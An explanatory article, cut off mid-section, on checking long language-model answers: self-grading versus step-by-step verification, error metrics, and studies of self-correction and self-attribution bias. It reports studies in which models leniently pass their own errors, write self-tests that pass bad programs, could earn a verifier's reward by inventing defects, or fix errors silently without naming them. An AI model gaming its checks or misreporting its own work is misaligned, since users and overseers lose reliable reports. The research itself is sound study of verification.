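# Checking Each Step Independently versus Letting a Model Grade Its Own Long Answer

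## What the two ways of checking are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write long answers such as multi-page proofs, legal memos, computer programs, and plans with dozens of steps. A long answer can have an error in one line and read well everywhere else. Because human checking is slow and expensive, people who rely on these answers often use a language model to check them.

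A user can ask a model whether a whole answer is right. In the simplest version, the model grades an answer it has just written. Alternatively, a program can split the answer into steps and check each one in a separate model call, a new request containing only that step and the material it depends on. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a paper on tracing errors in machine reasoning, calls the first method holistic verification and the second decomposition-based verification. It rates holistic verification as a strong baseline on many mathematical tasks, especially when the aim is only to accept or reject a full solution, so splitting the answer won't necessarily work better.

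### A plan with three faults

Suppose a tenant asks a model for a plan to end a lease on 30 June. The lease requires 60 days' notice, and a clause further down requires the tenant to send that notice by registered post. The model writes six steps:

1. The lease is to end on 30 June.
2. The lease requires 60 days' notice.
3. The last day for giving notice is therefore 31 May.
4. Write the landlord a letter giving notice for 30 June.
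5. Send the letter on 25 May, which leaves six days to spare.
6. Return the keys on 30 June.

Step 3 is wrong. Counting back 60 days from 30 June gives 1 May, while 31 May is only 30 days back. This is an error within a step, because the step starts from correct facts but uses them incorrectly. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls this a native error.

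The problem in step 5 is different because the reasoning is sound but the deadline it uses is wrong. If the deadline really were 31 May, posting the letter on 25 May would be fine, but that date gives the landlord only 36 days' notice instead of 60. This is an inherited error, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an "accumulation error", and it needs to be fixed in step 3.

The remaining fault is that no step deals with registered post, and that alone could invalidate the notice even if the tenant got every date right. In the English case *Mannai v Eagle Star* (1997), Lord Hoffmann said that if a clause requires notice on blue paper, a notice on pink paper is not valid, however clear its message (quoted in Niranjan, 2014).

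### What each checker receives and returns

Self-evaluation is the general term for a model judging its own answer, usually the whole answer at once. The result may be a grade, a yes or no, or a probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) used a probability. It showed a model a question, the model's own answer, and the options "True" and "False", then measured how likely the model made each option. The paper also notes that this might be hard because a model's own answers may lie close to the line it draws between valid and invalid, while answers from elsewhere may be easier to sort. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) examines whether such a verdict is any more informative than the likelihood the model gave the answer's words when it wrote them.

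In same-session review, the model checks its text in the same conversation that produced it. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides, gives a typical request: "Review the change you just made. Did you miss anything?" The checker receives the full history. In the lease example, that includes the tenant's request, the lease if the tenant pasted it in, any false starts, the plan, and anything the model wrote to defend the plan. The checker returns comments on the whole text.

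In a fresh-session review, the reviewer receives the text in a new conversation without that history. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines a strict version in which the reviewer gets only the finished text and a standard prompt. The prompt covers factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the real environment, possible misreadings and completeness. The reviewer returns a list of findings, which Song matches against known errors. Anthropic's *Best practices*, the documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, recommends a looser version in which the reviewer sees the changed lines of code and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning that led to the change.

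What the reviewer can catch depends on how much else goes into the new session. A reviewer with the plan but not the lease can still catch the wrong deadline, because steps 1 and 2 contain the facts needed to check it, but it cannot know about registered post. The UT Austin slides make the general point that the new context "is not automatically smarter".

The isolated step check shows the model even less. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) gives it the full text of the step's premises, the step itself, and an instruction to double-check the reasoning and end with "yes" or "no". *VeryTrace* (2026) adds the rule of inference that the step is supposed to follow, and leaves arithmetic to an ordinary program. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) checks a larger unit, a piece of a proof with its premises, its conclusion and the short argument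 between them.

All of this depends on knowing what a step's premises are. Mukherjee and colleagues give an exact definition. Write F(s | P) = 1 if the set P is enough to verify step s, and 0 if it is not. The premises P_i of step s_i are then a set of earlier steps such that

F(s_i | P_i) = 1, and F(s_i | P_i without s_j) = 0 for every s_j in P_i.

A step's premises are together enough to support it, and they are no longer enough if any one is removed. In a plan, given facts such as a lease clause can reasonably count as premises too. In the lease plan, the premises of step 3 are steps 1 and 2, and those of step 5 are steps 3 and 4. Mukherjee and colleagues used a language model to identify each step's premises. This adds a source of error, because a sound step looks unsupported if the model misses one of its premises.

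The call for step 3 contains an end date, a notice period and a claimed deadline, and the right answer is "no". The call for step 5 contains a posting date of 25 May and the wrong deadline from step 3, 31 May, so the right answer to the question asked is "yes". Catching the inherited error takes another pass. Mukherjee and colleagues trace the links between steps and mark any step that passed its own check but rests on one that failed. If the checker misses the wrong date in step 3, this pass won't mark step 5 either.

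When each step is checked independently, no call covers the omission, because there is no step to check. A reader of the whole plan could notice the gap, but language models are poor at this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on medical notes, some with a fact removed and some with content added or altered. It measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, with 0.5 equal to chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Song's fresh-session reviews show a similar gap, catching 48% of planted factual errors and 19% of planted omissions.

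Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text to point at. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models detected missing text much better when the researchers put a placeholder where it had been, which fits this explanation. A real reviewer has no placeholder, so Fox and colleagues instead had the model list the facts that the consultation established and then look for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of their two versions flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. The equivalent for the lease is to list its requirements first and then ask which step meets each one.

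### Three differences in one comparison

People often compare a model grading its own long answer with independent checkers going through it step by step. Several arrangements lie between those two:

| Arrangement | Text the checker judges in one call | History visible? | Is the author the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | Whole plan | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh-session review, same model | Whole plan | No | Yes |
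| Fresh-session review, different model | Whole plan | No | No |
| Isolated step checks, same model | One step, with its premises | No | Yes |
| Isolated step checks, different model | One step, with its premises | No | No |

Same-session review and isolated step checks by a different model differ in every column. If an experiment compares only those two and the step checks catch more errors, the reason could be that a short text is easier to judge, that the conversation history made the first checker lenient, or that the second model is better at the subject. The practical advice depends on the reason. If it is the history, the user can open a new conversation at almost no cost, but if it is the shorter text, the user has to pay for a call per step.

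To find out, an experimenter has to change one column and hold the others fixed. They can test the effect of the history by comparing same-session with fresh-session review, using the same model for both. They can test the effect of splitting by having the same model review either the whole plan or single steps, always in a fresh session. Crossing all three variables gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements, and running all eight would also show whether the variables interact, for instance whether history does harm only when the text is long. Even the unusual combinations are possible, since a researcher can paste the old conversation into a different model's prompt.

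Clean comparisons are hard to build in practice. In Song's first experiment, the same-session reviewer could see the original request but the fresh-session reviewer could not, so the experiment changed two things at once. Song (2026) acknowledges this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, adds that using a different model also changes how capable the reviewer is, and calls for a design that varies writer, reviewer and context separately.

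A checker may judge only one step while seeing many. In the baseline in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the model classifies a single step while seeing the question and every earlier step. In a check where the model sees only the premises, it still judges one step, so the two methods differ mainly in the context provided, though their prompts also differ somewhat.

Several teams have isolated the other variables more tightly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) separately varied whether an action came from a model or another source, and whether it appeared as the model's own earlier turn or in a user's message in a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents the same error once as the model's own output and once as outside input, so that only the apparent author changes. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward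 Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) kept the checking task byte-for-byte identical and changed only the conversation before it. They also ran a control with an unrelated exchange of the same length, to separate the effect of the earlier conversation's content from the effect of having any earlier conversation.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes a faulty step or answer, and a false alarm rejects a sound one. A false acceptance makes the tenant miss the deadline, while a false alarm sends someone to repair a step that was fine. False alarms are common. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps tends to report some even when nothing is wrong.

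Take an invented case of 100 steps, 10 of them faulty:

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty step (10) | 6 | 4 (false acceptances) |
| Sound step (90) | 2 (false alarms) | 88 |

Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

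The harmonic mean sits nearer the lower number, so a checker cannot make up for terrible recall with perfect precision.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94%, but a checker that passes everything would score 90% without catching any errors. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) describes this as a general problem with accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. It matters here because language models tend to approve most of what they read. The problem remains even in a fairly balanced test. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps of competition-level solutions, of which 1,080 were correct, so approving every step would score 58%.

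F1 can also mislead because, as Chicco and Jurman point out, it depends on which class is the target. A checker that passes everything has an F1 of 0 if the target is faulty steps, but an F1 of about 95% if the target is sound steps, with 90% precision and 100% recall. Pandit and colleagues warn that the "F1" in ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions that many of these studies use, is the harmonic mean of the share of sound items passed and the share of faulty items caught. They call this balanced F1. For the counts above, it is 74% rather than 67%, and for a checker that passes everything, it is 0.

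A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret on its own. It may fall because the checker has become better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, or because it flags fewer solutions of either kind. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore hold that any false-alarm rate should be reported with at least a detection rate on faulty solutions.

These numbers also depend on an answer key. Song counts any finding that matches no planted error as a false alarm, even if the finding is a real defect. Pandit and colleagues label a step incorrect if it derives from an earlier mistake, so under their rule a checker that passes step 5 of the lease plan has made a false acceptance. Mukherjee and colleagues would instead expect the isolated check to pass step 5 and the tracing of links to catch the inherited error. A count of steps also leaves out the missing registered post, so a checker could judge all six steps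 correctly, score 100% on every measure, and still leave the tenant with a notice that fails.

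## How well a model grades its own long answer

A model can use its verdicts on its own work to revise an answer or to choose among several. When revising, it rewrites an answer it has judged faulty, then judges the new version, and may repeat this many times. When choosing, it writes several answers to the same question and returns the one it rates highest. The model can spoil a good answer by revising it, or fail to choose a good answer it has already written.

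To revise its answer, a model has to detect that an error exists, locate it, and repair it. In the lease plan from earlier, a model that suspects the notice will arrive too late has detected an error. It locates the error if it points to step 3, and repairs it if it changes 31 May to 1 May. These abilities are worth measuring separately because a user who only wants to know whether to trust the plan needs only detection.

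### The 2023 experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could improve their answers without outside help. The model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer and answering again with the review in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

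| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, the researchers stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction with this kind of help. Without it, accuracy fell in all four rows. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so its first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight questions, but GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA covers the full set of 1,221. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer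 makes it more likely to switch. No wording they tried raised accuracy, though some lowered it less than others. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when asked to report serious problems, and only to 91.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

A little arithmetic explains why good solvers have the most to lose. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of right answers that revision spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

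accuracy after revision = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r,

and revision helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than ah. At 95.5% accuracy there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one. The model would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and matching brackets, and recorded the first mistake, if any, in each. For four of the tasks, human annotators without special expertise marked the mistakes and almost always agreed with one another. The models did far worse, and even the best, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in only 39.8% of solutions when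 it judged the whole text at once and 52.9% when it judged one step per call. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own work, was correct on 17.1% when it judged whole solutions.

Asking about every step also produced more false alarms on solutions without mistakes, since each extra call is another chance to reject a correct step. Most solutions in the set contained a mistake, so the overall score doesn't reflect much of this increase. Detection was also poor. Tyen and colleagues used each result to judge whether the final answer was right, and scored these judgments with a weighted F1. Rejecting every solution would have scored 78, and GPT-4 beat that on two of the five tasks when judging whole solutions.

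Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake in its own solution and had it rewrite that step and everything after it. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. With a random location the range was 5% to 22%, so some of the gain came from trying again. Even with the true location, rewriting spoiled up to 11% of the right answers, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. On the task of tracking shuffled objects, rewriting corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers (r) and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones (h). Tyen and colleagues calculate that at these rates a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would fall to 92.8%. The formula above gives a break-even accuracy of about 87%.

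### What newer models can do

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are much better at locating errors than earlier models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave Tyen and colleagues' test to several of them. OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 64% to 92% of solutions, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. On bracket matching, GPT-4 scored 17.1% and o3 scored 88.7%. The 2023 result therefore doesn't describe current models. But the solutions in this test were written by PaLM 2 and are short, averaging between 5 and 25 steps, so the test shows an improvement in finding errors generally, and a model's own long answer is harder to grade.

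On competition-level mathematics, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions by all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of faulty steps in its own solutions than in either other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and better on its own, so authorship can't fully explain the gap. A strong model's errors seem to be harder for any model to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 passed nearly everything. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 36% lower at criticizing its own reasoning than at criticizing other models'.

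Small models still check their own answers much as the models of 2023 did. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six small models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and a simple request to check the answer did not raise GSM8K accuracy for any of them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that smaller models often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones, while models with at least 12 billion parameters made better use of feedback.

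A model can also grade itself by writing tests, but its work can score well on them and still be bad. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), models wrote programs to play video games, along with tests for those programs. All 35 finished programs with valid tests scored at least 0.70 on those tests, but 15 played worse than a random player. In some runs, the model found a good strategy and later replaced it, because its revised tests were based on the same mistaken assumptions as the new strategy.

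In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, solve hard problems and revise its solutions for up to 20 rounds based on its own reviews. The scores it gave itself rose over the rounds, but its accuracy stayed flat. They then replaced its verdicts with true ones. In one version, the model was told only that its solution appeared to be incorrect, and in another it also received its own written criticism. Including the criticism raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on hard mathematics problems. So a model with unreliable verdicts can still write useful criticism, provided something else decides when to revise.

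### Choosing among its own answers

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested how well models choose among their own solutions to 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose whole-number answers can be graded exactly. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and chose one by its own judgment. GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer among its eight on 47 problems (54.7%) and chose a right one on 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it had a right answer but chose a wrong one.

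Jain expresses this as recovered headroom. The headroom is the distance between the accuracy of a single answer and that of a perfect chooser. *Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on small models, gives the formula:

share recovered = (accuracy of the chosen answer − accuracy of a single answer) / (accuracy of a perfect chooser − accuracy of a single answer).

Random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. If Jain used this formula, GPT-5.4-mini's single-answer accuracy was about 34.7%, since (41.9 − 34.7) / (54.7 − 34.7) = 0.36.

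GPT-5.4-mini chose better than the percentage makes it sound. When a right answer was available, it picked one 77% of the time, compared with about 63% for a random pick on the same assumption. Its judgment helped, but much less than a perfect chooser's would have.

The 41.9% measures how well the model selects among eight answers, not how accurately it judges each one, so it doesn't give the rate of false acceptances or false alarms. On the 39 problems where all eight answers were wrong, any choice was wrong, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model would have rejected them all. A model could also accept all eight answers and still choose well, as long as it rated the right one slightly higher. The experiment counts a solution with faulty reasoning and the right final number as a success, so it also has little bearing on proofs, where the reasoning itself must be correct.

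Jain argues that the gap is a structural limit on how far a model can improve by itself, and that it widens with capability, because the stronger generator had the larger absolute gap. An external verifier helped only when it was at least as capable as the generator. Two model families and 86 problems are weak evidence for a trend, and calling the limit "structural" may overstate the result, since the models' makers may have done little to train this skill.

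The headroom is large. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the pooled leaderboard attempts on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, include a success on 98.9% of the tasks. The attempts come from many systems, so the figure shows how much any good judge could gain. One obstacle is that judges asked for a single score often give competing solutions the same one. In *Blind Spots*, small models choosing from a shared pool of 32 attempts recovered less of the headroom than the larger GLM-5.2.

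### Models trained to check their own work

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against a fixed ceiling on how well a model can grade its own answers. The work began with a familiar failure, in which a model that wrote a proof and graded it in one go tended to rate it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then trained the model to grade proofs, and to grade its own honestly.

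Mathematicians gave each proof in a set a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier model to predict these scores. The verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the defects, so they trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the defects it listed were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

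The proof-writing model then had to submit each proof with a self-assessment in the same format. Leaving aside a check on formatting, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × (quality of the self-assessment).

A model that gives full marks to a worthless proof of its own gets a reward of 0, because its score is off by 1. If it gives the proof 0 and describes the flaws accurately, it gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. Solving the problem therefore brings the highest reward, but a model that can't solve it does better by marking its proof as wrong. The trained verifier sets the proof score, so when it misses a flaw, the proof-writing model is rewarded for missing it too. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to check.

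The trained model improved when it revised its own proofs over up to eight attempts, and the proofs it rated highest were better than its average ones. The developers' own verifier scored that experiment, so it's weaker evidence than the contest results, which human experts graded. In the contests, one model wrote and checked the proofs, starting from 64 proofs per problem with 64 analyses of each. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real defects in its proofs. These results came from thousands of checks per problem, so they don't show that a single self-assessment is reliable.

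*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think with separate generator, verifier and reviser roles. Aletheia extended this approach from competition problems to research mathematics. Wu and Raghunathan found a way to train the checker with fewer resources. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct one, so they had the model write reviews while seeing the correct solution, then trained it to write similar reviews without it. On the hardest of their science questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 1.5% with no checking, 2.1% with untrained self-checking and 21.0% with the trained checker. A model about 30 times larger scored 8.0% without any checking.

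Special training may not be necessary. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) cites an independent team whose loop of verification and refinement solved five of six IMO problems with ordinary commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. This can be reconciled with Huang and colleagues' result. First attempts at olympiad problems are mostly wrong, so revision can fix many answers and spoil few, whereas GPT-4 already scored 95.5% on school mathematics. The later models are also better at finding errors.

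Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is a general reason to expect checking to work. For example, finding the root of an equation may take a page, but substituting it back takes a line. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, which covers reasoning and planning tasks, objects that this argument from complexity theory is irrelevant to the extent that models retrieve approximate answers instead of computing them. An easy check also helps only if the model uses it. In *S²R* (2025), models that checked an answer by solving the problem again leaned toward calling it correct, probably because the earlier solution influenced them, while checks from a different angle gave more balanced verdicts. Many long answers, such as legal memos, have no such quick check and have to be read through.

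### Rechecks inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models also check themselves partway through their working, with remarks such as "let me check". In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four open models solve competition mathematics problems, then split the working into steps and used GPT-5 to label each one. Steps in which the model reflected on its own reasoning often made up around a third of the total. For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the rest were changes of strategy. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

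The rechecks may still be useful despite that figure. If 95% of a model's intermediate results are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them. To judge the rechecks, one would need to know how many wrong results they missed, which Long and colleagues did not count. The share of useful rechecks also varies with how they are collected. In a separate pool of 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, GPT-5 labeled about 30% as necessary.

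In the intervention experiment, a program inserted a sentence whenever a model began a recheck, telling it that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every recheck this way shortened the working by 11% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, averaged over five test sets, so the rechecks did catch some errors. A selective version looked up 30 similar rechecks from the pool and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This shortened the working by 8% to 9%, while average accuracy rose by about half a percentage point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. Models seem to recheck too often, and their rechecks seem only weakly related to where errors are likely. The proportion of reflection was even higher on the easier MATH500 problems than on the harder AIME problems.

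Rechecking matters more when there is an error to find. von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning from nine models, inserted a false step or an invented fact, and let each model continue. The models usually recovered and reached the right answer, and expressions of doubt such as "wait" were central to this recovery. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, even though the content was the same. The test used only problems that all the models could already solve, so recovery may be rarer on harder ones. These results also concern checking during writing, and a model that has recovered from several errors may still misjudge its finished answer.

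### Longer answers

"Lost in the middle" refers to models using facts near the start and end of a long text better than facts in between, and "context rot" refers to their performance getting worse as the input grows. The usual tests of both effects have a model find or use a fact in a long text. This is mostly retrieval, since the question tells the model what to look for, whereas a grader has to notice a fault that nobody has described, often by comparing passages that are far apart. Poor retrieval would certainly hurt grading, but a model that retrieves well may still grade poorly.

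He et al. directly tested how well models grade long reasoning. Their 1,236 samples average 16 sections and about 4,400 tokens, the word fragments that models read. The checker had to identify every faulty section. The best model tested, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 of only 40.8%, and performance was markedly lower on texts of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on texts of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which are trained to score reasoning piece by piece, changed less in performance as length grew but were worse overall, with a best F1 of 29.2%. Their smaller change with length is consistent with short units being easier to judge, but doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of checker also differ in their training and often in size.

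More recent judges tend to become less accurate as outputs get longer on some kinds of text but not others. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, with expert judgments for comparison. They split each of six datasets into quarters by length and tested four strong judges, including Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets: research reports in their original layout, scientific surveys, and reasoning whose final answer the judge had to mark right or wrong. On another set of research reports, accuracy peaked in the second quarter. It showed no consistent decline on creative writing or medical reviews.

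Of the six datasets, the reasoning dataset is the closest to self-grading, though the judges were grading other models' work. Giving them a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%, so much of the difficulty came from not knowing the right answer. On research reports, length could mislead judges in another way. One response of about 12,000 tokens spent only a few sentences on what the user had asked but included a great deal of material that looked relevant. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

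Neither study isolates the effect of length, because the longer texts answer different questions, which may also be harder. A cleaner test would plant the same error in a short solution and in a copy padded with sound but unnecessary steps. The number of judgments per call is a separate variable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking many criteria in one call saves money but lowers accuracy somewhat, even when the text under review stays the same.

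## Whether authorship and conversation history make a model lenient

Unlike an outside reader, a model that reviews a plan in the conversation where it wrote it is the plan's author and has the earlier conversation in its context. Either difference might make it pass errors that it would catch in someone else's work. But a model may also pass an error because it can't recognize that error in any setting, in which case changing the setting won't help. To separate these explanations, researchers keep the text identical and change only where it appears.

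A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled with a role, and these labels are the only explicit record of who wrote what. Researchers can therefore easily put text the model never wrote under the model's label, or put the model's own work in a user message.

### The same error under two labels

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* does this with wrong answers. In one condition the error sits in the model's own turn, and the model continues writing from there. In the other, the same question and the same error arrive together in a user's message, and the model replies. Tsui counts how often the model reaches the right final answer in each condition and defines the blind spot as

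blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot is 0 if the label makes no difference and 1 if the model corrects some errors in the user's message but none in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was given 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems, each with a reasoning error that GPT-4.1 had inserted. It reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974 ≈ 0.328, which means that it lost about a third of its corrections when the error was in its own turn.

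The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models answering without a separate reasoning phase. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because one of the three test sets consists of trivial questions such as 1 + 1. On that set, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in user messages but 42.7% of those in its own turn.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. On the school mathematics set, the 14 models' average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% they reached when the error came from the user. Adding "But" or "However" also worked, though less well.

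Training had a similar effect. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included self-corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, but the model improved on mathematical tests, so the training seems to have taught a habit rather than facts. On the school mathematics set, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The ratio slightly overstates the improvement, because accuracy on errors from the user fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

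Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training conversations, which contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct itself. In several widely used collections, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians in two collections generated by reasoning models are 30 and 170. Accordingly, reasoning models show little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with its reasoning phase off and 89.4% with it on. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about current models that reason before they answer.

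Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the label itself matters. Tsui measured the average difference in internal activity between the two conditions and subtracted it while a model was processing an error in its own turn. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the model's internal activity in this direction, so the word seems to work in a different way.

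### Errors the models made themselves

Tests with inserted errors show that the label has an effect, but they exaggerate how much changing it would help in ordinary use. Most inserted errors are slips that the model could easily have avoided. A model's natural errors cluster where it is weak, and there it may be no better at spotting an error than at avoiding one.

Tsui tested this on three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using errors the models had made on mathematics and factual questions and left uncorrected. When the errors appeared in a user's message, as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test set.

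Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The label's effect may still be smaller than these figures. Accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by construction, because the test uses only errors that the model had left uncorrected. The model might also have caught some of them if asked to look again in the same conversation. In the lease plan, a model that wrote 31 May through carelessness may catch the mistake in a new conversation, but one that can't count back 60 days will repeat it.

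### Naming the error when asked to check

The model is not asked for a review in either of Tsui's conditions. It continues its answer when the error is in its own turn, whereas it is expected to respond to the content of a user's message. A person who wants a same-session review asks for one explicitly, and that request might be enough to remove the difference.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In other versions, they kept this request and also repeated the claim verbatim in a user's message, as a calculator's output, or in a block labeled as memory. A separate model judged whether the response explicitly called the claim wrong.

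Repeating the claim under an outside label raised this rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points with the most effective label. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on arithmetic rose from 53.3% to 93.3% when the claim reappeared in a plain user message. Starting the message with "Wait", which worked so well for Tsui, added little here, and a plain message did at least as well in 10 of the 12 combinations.

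Repeating a claim also draws the model's attention to it, which could account for the gain by itself. Chen and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-72B, which identified the wrong claim as wrong 16.7% of the time when given only the request. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added 6.7 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Setting it apart in a neutral tag added 23.3 points, and putting it in the memory block added 53.3 points. A little under half of the largest gain therefore came from making the claim stand out, and the rest came from the memory label. A general warning that the model's previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

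Final answers hardly changed, however. The models often worked out the right value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. This is harmless if the user only wants the answer, but a reviewer has to report errors, and a silent correction leaves the faulty step in place. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check a claim but lack a way to treat part of their own reasoning as a separate object that they can reject.

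Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the error unprompted, so the percentages don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. More seriously, every item in this experiment and in Tsui's main test contained an error, so neither can show whether a model judged better or was just more ready to object.

### Rating correct and faulty code

Khullar and colleagues tested models on both correct and faulty work. They asked models to write patches (small code changes) for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The models then rated each patch for correctness on a ten-point scale, and the software's own tests determined whether it worked. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

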